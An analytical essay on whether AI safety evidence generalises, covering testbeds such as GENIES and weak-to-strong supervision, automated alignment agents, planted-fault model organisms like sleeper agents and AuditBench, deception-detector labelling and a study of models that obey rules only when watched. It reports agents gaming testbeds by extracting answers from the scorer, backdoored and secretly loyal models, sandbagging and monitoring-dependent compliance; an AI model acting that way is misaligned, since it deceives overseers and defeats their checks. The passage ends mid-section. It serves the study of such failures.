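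Outsiders often lack information about how developers build and deploy a model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that restrictions on this information threaten the conclusions researchers can draw from the model. Arguments from common descent have the same problem because they require a family tree, and an outsider may not know whether two commercial models share a base model. Trott hopes that researchers will eventually produce a "phylogeny" of language models that predicts which pairs share which mechanisms.

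Descent is also weaker evidence for models than for animals. Each generation of animals has to survive to reproduce, but no comparable constraint forces fine-tuning to preserve honesty, and fine-tuning on a small dataset can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Common descent is probably better evidence that models share properties that later training tends to leave unchanged, such as much of the knowledge from pretraining, than that they share properties post-training is meant to change. Developers can also train a model on another model's output, so traits may pass between models that share no ancestor.

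Robustness analysis is the easiest strategy to start with because many open models are available. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues) re-examined published results with 41 open-weight models from distinct families. It used the false belief task, which tests whether a reader can track a character's mistaken beliefs. Much of the earlier work had relied on a few closed models.

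Safety testers could repeat an experiment across models in the same way, but testing 41 models doesn't provide 41 independent checks. Developers train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their models may share faults, as separately written versions of a program did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The available models also aren't a representative sample, as Trott notes. For a more informative sample, testers should choose models that differ as much as possible in the features that might affect the result, including some smaller and less capable than Heron and some larger and more capable. If the model in question is the most capable in the world, testers can't include a more capable one.

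## Can a safety method be validated on analogous problems with known answers?

If Heron is the most capable model in the world, people may also be unable to grade its work. Its plan for building a safe successor could convince every human reviewer and still be bad. Other behaviour is too dangerous to let happen even once. For such cases, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, suggests that developers and regulators ask how effective the developer's safety tools are instead of how safe this particular system is. He thinks the effectiveness of the tools is much easier to find out.

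Aerospace engineers test rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers because launches are expensive. Clymer's equivalent is a testbed, a problem analogous to making an AI system safe but much easier to grade. Suppose Heron's developer has a training method meant to keep a model honest on questions no human can answer, so nobody can grade the result. The developer can instead train the model with it on questions that ten-year-olds can answer, then check whether the model stays honest on questions that only people with PhDs can answer.

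### The premise that carries the analogy

Written out in full, the argument for Heron has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can grade Heron's honesty on questions beyond human experts.
2. People can grade how well the training method carries honesty from school questions to PhD questions.
3. The method succeeds at that step.
4. *(The analogy.)* The step from school questions to PhD questions resembles the step to questions beyond human experts in whatever decides whether the method works.
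5. The developer trained Heron by this method.
6. Therefore, Heron is probably honest on questions beyond human experts.

Tests can support premises 2 and 3, and the developer's records can support premise 5. Checking premise 4 directly would mean grading Heron on questions that, under premise 1, cannot be graded, so the developer faces Steel's circle again. A good track record on smaller steps, such as from primary to secondary school and from secondary school to university, would make premise 4 more plausible, but that record can never include the last step.

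The argument appeals to anyone making a claim about a class of models, because premise 5 can be true of every model a company trains, including next year's. But the same procedure can produce models that behave differently, as the copies of BERT did, so testers should run a method several times on a testbed before counting it as a success.

### From Python to US history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a testbed of this kind in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They tested whether reward models, which developers use to train other models, learned to favour responses that follow instructions. A reward model judges which of two responses to an instruction is better. They chose to test instruction-following rather than honesty because a developer could in principle ask for honesty, or any other good behaviour, in an instruction.

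The researchers created 69 distribution shifts, each of which pairs one dataset for training with a different one for testing. Some shifts simply make the two datasets very different, for instance in subject, difficulty or language. Meta's LLaMA-30B did well on these. After training on Python programming problems, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, which was 87% of the accuracy the researchers thought it could reach. It also did fairly well on hard visual puzzles after training on easy ones.

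Other shifts test for a particular mistake, and the model often failed these tests. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred plainly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also preferred responses that repeated common misconceptions. Apparently it had learned to recognise something that usually goes with following instructions, such as sounding like a helpful person on the internet.

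Even before fine-tuning, a language model predicts some responses better than others, and a tester can treat the better-predicted response as the model's choice. Across the shifts, the fine-tuned model picked the correct response 66% of the time on average, but it agreed with the original model's choice 70% of the time. Clymer and colleagues couldn't establish why it matched the original model more often than the correct answer.

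The GENIES benchmark consists of the 15 most challenging shifts between training and test data, and was used to compare seven ways of adapting a model. Each was scored by its improvement over the untrained model, on a scale where about 48% would mean that the model used all of its capabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%. The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's activations, scored 12%, but it did about as well as guessing or worse on six of the 15 shifts. When the training and test data came from the same source, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate (94% against 86%), so a developer who tested only that case would have picked the method that did worse on the shifts.

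The shifts that gave LLaMA-30B trouble were mostly the same ones that troubled smaller models, which is encouraging for reasoning from small models to large ones. Across all 69 shifts, the correlation with LLaMA-30B's results was 0.74 for a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.90 for a 7-billion one and 0.95 for a 13-billion one. However, these models are all within about a factor of ten of each other in size, and Clymer and colleagues don't know how far the pattern extends. Larger models improved on the shifts that were merely extreme, but on average they didn't improve on the ones that probe for mistakes.

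### Weak supervisors and strong students

In December 2023, a month after GENIES, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a testbed for the related problem of how people can supervise models much smarter than they are. They used a small model in place of the human supervisors. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples, many of which it got wrong. Then they fine-tuned a much stronger model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to get a performance ceiling for comparison.

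They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 12/20 = 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling model, which is trained on the correct labels, gets 1. PGR isn't a failure rate. The student in this example gets 28% of the answers wrong, and a student with a PGR of 1 would still get 20% wrong.

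The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size |
| Judging ChatGPT's responses | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

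The last task most resembles how developers train models to behave well, and it had the worst results. No method worked on every task. A training objective that reinforces the student's own confident answers raised the typical PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap between the models was largest. Training in steps through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but hardly at all on the language datasets and not at all with ChatGPT's responses.

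Burns and colleagues named two differences between their setup and the real problem, both of which could make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily copy human mistakes, whereas the students were never specifically trained to imitate small models. Second, the students were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, which probably included material close to the test questions. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any text, and may be harder to draw out. To check whether the second difference mattered, the team had an older image classifier supervise image models pretrained without labels. The students again did much better than their supervisor, which is reassuring, but only for image models.

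Later theory fits these results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors, and traces the main limitations to the weak supervisor and the training objective. It advises against training the student for too long, because the student will start to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this happen. On the language datasets, stopping at the ideal moment raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but identifying that moment required the correct answers, which nobody has in the real problem.

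### Methods that fit the testbed too well

Clymer also suggested rewarding AI systems for progress on testbeds, hoping that even a badly aligned model would then have to contribute real safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried something close to this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), with nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for ways to train a model with 4 billion parameters using labels from one with half a billion. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

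At face value, this nearly solves the testbed, but Clymer had warned that people can solve a testbed in ways that don't matter for safety. His example is TrojAI, a benchmark for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular pattern in the input. Some high-scoring methods search for simple patterns, which works because most patterns in the benchmark happen to be simple, but someone hiding a real trojan could choose a complicated one.

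The agents found many tricks of this kind. In the maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. In the programming problems, they ran the code, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had worked hard to make the testbeds difficult to game, but none of them had predicted these tricks. Some of the tricks even passed tests on data from a different source.

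Clymer replies that designers should start early and expect to revise a testbed many times. That is sensible, but automated search makes the problem worse. Suppose that none of 150 methods would work on the real problem, and that each has an independent 2% chance of passing the testbed through luck or a shortcut. If someone proposes just one method and it passes, that is fairly strong evidence for the method, since only one useless method in 50 would pass. If agents try all 150 and report the winner, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, about 95%. A pass is then almost no evidence until someone repeats it on a testbed that wasn't used in the search.

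Wen and colleagues did repeat it, moving two methods found on a dataset of chat responses to the maths and programming problems without letting the agents redesign them. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on maths. They then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they elicited the model's knowledge poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preference. One disappointing trial doesn't refute the method, but this was the step from testbed to real use, and the PGR of 0.97 was a poor guide to the result.

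### Ten chosen failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a broader study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small open model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 try to provoke the fault in conversation.

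The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In the seven cases where experienced human researchers had submitted proposals, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the methods reported in the study came from those 39.

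The agents reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. In the conversations about deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model averaged 7.5 and the winning method lowered this to 5.7. A method from the middle of the ranking did just as well, at 5.4. For prompt injection, a fault in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1. After training, scores on a test of following detailed instructions fell for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. The study's check for lost ability was too coarse to reject methods that caused drops of that size.

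The study also supports another of Clymer's warnings, that success on similar testbeds proves little. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, and its winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark of disguised harmful requests, and almost none of their improvement carried over to the other benchmarks.

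Clymer proposes varying a testbed in every respect that is irrelevant to the analogy, much as a cancer trial should include many kinds of patient. If a method keeps models honest when they move from easy questions to hard ones, testers should also try it across subjects and personas, because difficulty may not be a special case. But designers have to know which respects matter. The extreme shifts in GENIES varied in subject, difficulty, language and format, yet a model could still do well on many of them by preferring responses that resembled ordinary internet text. The researchers discovered this only because they also wrote examples in which the right response looked unusual.

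### Failures that nobody has described yet

If a safety method succeeds on ten known faults, Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods still gives a 1 in 12 chance that it will fail on the next one. The rule also assumes that the next fault comes from the same pool as the first ten. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers had already studied widely and could measure with public benchmarks. They also required the untrained model to score below 0.9 on every safety benchmark, so that there was room for improvement. This requirement would have excluded a fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations, because the model would score about 0.999 on a simple pass-or-fail benchmark.

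A more basic difficulty is that the agents ran a separate search for each of the ten faults, guided by benchmarks for that fault, rather than finding one treatment for all ten. If nobody knows about a fault, there is no benchmark to guide the search, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore supports the claim that if someone discovers a new fault and builds several good benchmarks for it, agents can probably reduce it in small models. This would be valuable after an incident, but it gives a regulator no reason to believe that Heron has no undiscovered faults.

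One name, such as "deception", may cover several faults. The researchers distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and note that a fix for one need not work for the other. They deliberately chose hidden benchmarks that shared a mechanism with the visible ones. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the hidden benchmarks can't show whether a treatment for one kind of deception prevents another. The paper's term "well-characterized" describes the evidence better than the study's broader title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

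In a follow-up experiment closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on the same audit that the researchers reported, so this result is weaker evidence about other faults than the tests on hidden benchmarks are.

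Researchers could test the claim about unknown faults more directly by giving the agents benchmarks for nine faults, letting them train a model, and only then measuring a tenth fault that the agents had never heard of. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the faults of each new generation of AI systems from what people knew about earlier generations. Testing this method on past generations would show how often such predictions come true. Neither approach would reveal a kind of fault that has no precedent, but both would produce a track record, which does not yet exist.

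*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems doing alignment research may produce work that looks compelling but contains serious errors that neither people nor other systems notice, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage it. The developer would then be confident in a model that isn't safe. Benchmarks offer some protection, because a score doesn't depend on whether a reviewer finds an argument persuasive. But a score can't show whether the benchmark resembles the real problem, so someone still has to judge that.

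### Questions that people can already answer

A method may also succeed on a testbed only because the cases are easy. Clymer and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting what the untrained model could already do and keeping the shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. Those shifts were hard for a model from 2023, so testers would have to choose new ones for Heron.

Harder questions don't entirely solve the problem, because people wrote the answers. A model can do well on every task in GENIES by imitating human judgement, and Clymer and colleagues accept that methods which work there may stop working on tasks that people can't judge. This is a serious weakness in premise 4, because the known answers that make the testbed useful may also be the reason the method works on it.

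They suggest using tasks at which models already outperform people but that are easy to grade. One is predicting the next word of a text, which anyone can grade by looking up the actual word. This would test whether a method still works beyond human ability. But a model has little to gain from lying about the next word, so success there would be weak evidence that the method works on a model with a reason to deceive. To build a testbed with real deception, researchers usually have to train a model to deceive.

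## Do models built with known faults represent models that acquire faults in ordinary training?

Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model they have deliberately trained to have a known fault. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as flies, worms and mice that biologists study in place of others. Researchers build these models because they need test cases with known answers. They can't use Heron to test a method for detecting secret goals if nobody knows whether Heron has one. When they plant a secret goal in a model themselves, they can check the method's result against what they planted.

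A model organism, meaning a model deliberately built with a known fault, can show that a fault is possible. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the input, and found that the behaviour could survive later safety training. One example is enough to show that this can happen, so it doesn't matter much whether the model was typical. But the researchers used demonstrations to train the behaviour into the models, so the experiment couldn't show that ordinary training would ever produce it.

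The other claim is that a method finds or removes a fault. To support this claim, the model organism must resemble the models on which people will use the method. Specifically, planted faults must resemble naturally acquired ones in whatever the method detects. The testbed argument needs the same kind of premise, but it uses a gradable problem instead of a planted fault.

### What flies and worms represent

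Biologists have had longer to think about what makes one organism a good stand-in for others. In *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) distinguish an organism's representational scope, the range of other organisms to which researchers extend their results, from its representational target, the phenomena they use it to study. They reserve the name "model organism" for the few species with both a wide scope and a wide target, such as the fruit fly and the nematode worm *C. elegans*, and call the rest experimental organisms. Turtles, for example, are useful for studying how soft tissue turns into bone, but biologists don't expect them to explain much about yeast.

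By this definition, AI researchers' model organisms are experimental organisms. Each has a narrow target, usually a single fault, but researchers often hope its scope is wide enough to include models far larger than the one they trained.

Biologists justify applying findings from one species to others mainly by shared ancestry. Researchers found genes that control programmed cell death in *C. elegans* and later found corresponding genes in people. Both species had inherited them from a common ancestor. Copies of Heron with planted faults would also share an ancestor with Heron, and probably most of its internal machinery. But the planted fault would have no common origin with a fault that Heron acquired in ordinary training. Any resemblance between the two faults would mean that different kinds of training happened to produce similar results, and researchers would need evidence of that.

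Biologists didn't always have this evidence when they started. Ankeny and Leonelli describe early claims about how widely results would apply as resting on a "promissory note", because nobody had yet sequenced the genomes that could support them. Researchers mostly chose species that were small, cheap and quick to breed, and several classic choices turned out to be unusual members of their groups. Kaplan, in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, finds that neuroscientists rarely choose organisms for how well they represent other species, although extrapolation depends on it. In cases like cell death, researchers could eventually confirm the claims by examining the human genes directly. AI researchers have also chosen their model organisms largely for convenience, and they have just begun to check whether the results apply to other models.

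### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with planted faults, built to compare tools for finding such faults. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training it on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers made two versions of each model, using different kinds of further training to stop it from admitting the behaviour.

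The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model, usually with the help of one extra tool, and then had ten guesses at what was wrong. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. Some of the success rates were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
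| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools all worked through the model's text. Tools that examine or alter the model's activations helped on some of the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on comparable models trained on demonstrations, where the rate stayed at about 34%. The researchers also found that a tool could find the right clue without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool, couldn't pick out the clue from irrelevant output, or identified the clue but didn't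 draw the right conclusion.

Averages also hid large differences between behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's records, the agent discovered that a model deferred too readily to users, compared with 17 runs without them. For a planted concern with animal welfare, the count fell from 60 without the records to 37 with them.

The auditing agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, whichever kind of further training they had received. On models trained on demonstrations, the same tool helped much less, and its advantage largely disappeared after the more effective kind of further training. A laboratory that had built only document-trained models would have overestimated its auditing agent.

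Another reason not to apply these percentages to Heron is that the agent knew each model had a planted behaviour. The agent could also make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A developer auditing Heron doesn't know whether it has a fault, so the developer also needs to know how often the auditor would report one in a healthy model.

### The Model Organism Lottery

In AuditBench, some models displayed their planted behaviour more strongly than others, which might explain why they were easier to audit. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of this difference. They used two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and planted three harmless quirks:

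- belief in eight false facts about baking cakes;
- a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up;
- a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context.

They used seven training methods for each quirk. One trained on demonstrations, one on documents, and one on pairs of better and worse answers. Three more repeated these with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh worked the quirk into data from OLMo's own post-training, to imitate how a fault might arise there. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the final test, nearly all showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the rate for the model made by the seventh method.

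With some repeat runs, this gave 61 models. The researchers also made 96 distilled copies by training a fresh model on the output of one that already had the quirk. They then tried to recover the quirks by four techniques:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering exaggerates the difference between the quirky model's activations and the original's while the model writes, and an AI investigator guesses the quirk from the resulting text.
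- The logit lens translates activations from inside the network into the words they would favour if the network stopped there.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for the way representations change from layer to layer.

Activation oracles identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in the trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled copies. The difference ranged from 5.3 to 55 percentage points, even though the copies showed the same quirks about as often. The oracles averaged 10.8% on models made by the seventh method, which was meant to be the most realistic.

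These differences affect how much a clean audit should reassure a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has a hidden fault, then runs a tool that never raises false alarms and finds nothing. If the tool detects 41.1% of such faults, the reviewer's probability should fall to 6.1%. If it detects 10.8%, the probability should fall only to 9.0%. The detection rate for Heron depends on which organisms its faults would resemble, which nobody knows.

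Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent difference between training methods that a developer could correct for, such as one method always making quirks twice as easy to find as another. The order of the methods from easiest to hardest changed with the quirk, the technique used to find it, and the base model. For example, OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for the Italian food quirk but clearly different ones for cake baking. The most consistent result was that quirks planted by the seventh method were the hardest or second hardest to find with oracles and steering, for every quirk and both base models, though there was an exception with the logit lens.

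Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves obvious traces in a model's activations, and that mixing in unrelated data makes these traces fainter. This suggested that mixing could be a simple way to make model organisms more realistic. Szablewski and colleagues later made eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models. Mixing lowered the detection rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

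Chance in training doesn't seem to explain the spread. When the researchers retrained the cake-baking models with the data in two other orders, the results barely changed, whereas the hundred copies of BERT differed greatly on misleading sentences. The stable results are limited evidence, though, because the techniques rarely found the cake quirk, which left little room for the results to vary.

All of this evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters, and a preference for lasagne is very different from deception. Larger models might represent their habits in a more orderly way that makes them easier to read. Szablewski and colleagues think their models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour, and recommend repeating the work with larger models and faults that matter for safety. They also expect faults that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, but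 haven't tested this. If they are right, faults acquired in ordinary training would be harder to detect than those in their hardest test.

The techniques worked best when they compared a model with its original, quirk-free version. Frontier models often have no such version. If Heron went wrong gradually during training, there may be no earlier version that is both similar enough to compare and known to be sound. The authors recommend testing every technique on organisms made in many different ways, and always reporting how strongly each organism shows its behaviour.

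### When is a false answer a deception?

Anyone can check whether a model steers conversations towards submarines by reading what it writes. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, which they need to test a deception detector. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They describe three problems with labelling cases.

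Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think and would play differently against someone else. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Such a model is probably more like the opossum, since nothing suggests that it wants Alice to believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. For example, a dog that whines to go out may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, it probably has no theory about what the owner thinks.

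Second, the model may be playing a part. One test in the MASK benchmark tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President then asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also described its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it often named an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so it is unclear whether a detector should react.

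Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt really convinced the model, it would be wrong to label its response as "lying about its identity".

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems:

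| Workaround | Attraction | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take the labels from the model's written reasoning | A model that writes down a plan to deceive is a clear case | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest", and future models may do more of it |
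| Fine-tune a model to lie or to hold a known belief | Researchers control the training | They still have to test whether the model has the belief or intention |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | Actions can contradict words | Each case has more possible explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in such tasks |
| Train the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm that it has worked without the missing examples |

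They had first hoped that the third workaround, building model organisms, would solve the problem, but they concluded that fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, so training it to lie may just give it a reflex. Researchers can try to implant a belief by training a model on documents that treat it as true, but whether this works depends partly on how plausible the belief is. To find out whether the model believes it, they then need the same tests they would use on any other model.

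### How far the labelling problem reaches

The objection affects the two claims for model organisms differently. Hubinger and colleagues' result, that a triggered behaviour can survive safety training, holds even if the behaviour is a reflex. The objection weakens AuditBench only slightly as a test for finding flattery or self-promotion, because those labels describe what a model does. It applies fully when someone uses a model trained to lie to validate a lie detector for Heron. Researchers at Anthropic found that simple classifiers applied to a model's activations could catch sleeper agents, but Smith and colleagues cite the same work as a sign that the agents' behaviour may be a conditioned reflex. A detector that picks up the reflex could miss a model that decides to lie through reasoning.

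The same doubt applies when a detector fails on a model built to lie. Such a model may lie by reflex, which even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not flag, so the failure wouldn't prove the detector useless. Compactin, similarly, failed to lower cholesterol in rats but worked in people.

Smith and colleagues and the AuditBench researchers draw different lessons from the same observation, which is that models with planted faults tend to confess when asked. For Sheshadri and colleagues, this suggests that a model knows about its behaviour, so the planting worked. For Smith and colleagues, a ready confession suggests that any deception wasn't very strategic. Both can be right, since a model may know that it flatters people and have no plan to hide it. But then the secrecy in AuditBench is a second trained habit, added on top of the first, and finding it doesn't show that an auditor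 could outwit a model with its own reasons for secrecy. (Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so the question about playing a part arises here as well.)

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors tested on simple cases work on serious ones, though they don't claim that the detectors will fail. They say a developer would need to show that a detector works before pausing a valuable product because it had gone off. They recommend ruling out play-acting more carefully, studying how a model's beliefs change with context, and looking at complex tasks in which models cheat to obtain a reward.

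### Faults that training might have produced

To address the concern that planted faults are artificial, researchers could try to produce faults through realistic training. In *three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward distinguishes natural model organisms from constructed ones, which researchers train directly for the property they want to study, in ways no developer would use for a real product. Realistic training is less reliable than direct training, however, and may not produce the fault at all.

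Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tried the realistic approach with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They gave it traits that ordinary training could plausibly produce, such as a strong drive to be helpful, but never showed it an example of scheming. They then trained it on office tasks in which a company rule conflicted with helping the user, and rewarded only the quality of its work and obedience to the rule. They measured how much more often the model obeyed when it was being monitored than when it wasn't. Across the three kinds of task, the average gap grew from between 1 and 18 percentage points before the office-task training to between 43 and 95 points after it.

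This experiment answers some of the doubts about labels. The researchers changed whether anyone was watching and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, which is the kind of test Smith and colleagues recommend. The model also had to discover the monitoring for itself, so it wasn't just acting out a scenario from its instructions. In every run, its written reasoning linked obedience to being watched in at least 92% of monitored cases. However, another AI model labelled the reasoning, and the researchers haven't yet checked those labels against human judgement.

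The experiment supports the claim that this kind of behaviour can grow under a reward that doesn't favour it, which is a stronger possibility claim than the one from sleeper agents. It doesn't show how likely this is in practice. The researchers chose the traits so that the behaviour would follow from them. After the same final training, a comparison model without those traits showed no such behaviour in two of the three kinds of task. In the third it showed some, but this came from following the rules rather than from reasoning about being watched. The result appeared in full on one other base model, partly on a second, and not at all on Nvidia's Nemotron models. A developer whose model resembled Nemotron might reasonably be less worried, if it knew which resemblances mattered.

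### Is the organism healthy?

A biologist would distrust a drug trial on mice that were already ill. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that AI researchers often work with the equivalent, because training that plants a fault can damage the rest of the model. They reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all 11 reported how often their models showed the planted behaviour, but none fully reported whether the models could still hold a normal conversation. (This may be slightly unfair to AuditBench, which does include a check on whether its models still follow instructions.) They propose scoring every organism against its original model on three criteria:

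| Criterion | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Installed behaviour | How often the model shows the behaviour when it should, and how often it does so when the trigger is missing |
| Preserved capability | Scores on general knowledge, conversation and, where relevant, a specialist subject |
| Naturalness | Whether another AI model can tell its written reasoning from the original's, and whether its activations on unrelated text give the fault away |

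They applied these criteria to two existing collections, Pando and the Lottery. Pando's models make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. They had been trained to answer only yes or no, so they gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. This made them harder to audit, though the difficulty was unrelated to secrecy. On naturalness of reasoning, they scored less than half as well as the original model. In the Lottery, two models with false beliefs about baking cakes each expressed those beliefs 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself when asked ordinary questions.

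This damage affected what the tools could find. Across 19 of the Lottery's models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). A damaged organism can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Minder and colleagues worried about the opposite, that the traces of narrow training make tools look better than they are. Either could be true of a given organism, so a developer who knows only that it is unrealistic can't tell whether to adjust the detection rate up or down.

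Wang and colleagues' own experiments make the direction look even less predictable. They trained medical models to have one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less about a bias concerning women and arthritis in models that had remained better at conversation (−0.40).

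Their remedies are to train on pairs of better and worse answers instead of on sample answers alone, to mix in general chat data only for a specific reason, and to average the finished model's parameters with the original's, which moves the organism back towards the healthy model. In one example of averaging, a small move left the bias about as strong as before, and a larger one weakened it too much. Mixing in chat data made the reasoning look less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the formatting of the added conversations.

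Other recent projects suggest that such checks are spreading, though not all of them lead to changes. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes organisms that underperform on purpose and scores them partly on whether they do so only on the hard problems they were meant to fail, alongside tests of general ability and consistent preferences. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model trained to serve the user still claimed on 5% of questions to serve the program that graded it, and on 7% to serve OpenAI's leadership. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports slightly lower ability and much shorter answers after training, and treats both as acceptable for its purpose. The same paper also reports a shortcut on one benchmark, where the first word of the prompt almost perfectly predicted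 whether the model would show its planted sign of awareness, so a detector could have scored well by reading only that word.

Failing these checks can rule out an organism, but passing them doesn't prove that it is a good one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that researchers could over-optimise for the scores. The scores also compare an organism with a healthy original, whereas a model that went wrong in ordinary training might be very unlike its healthy version. For example, months of reward for finishing tasks by any means might have changed much more than its honesty. An organism could therefore get a perfect score for naturalness and still not resemble that model.

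### Comparing planted faults with real ones

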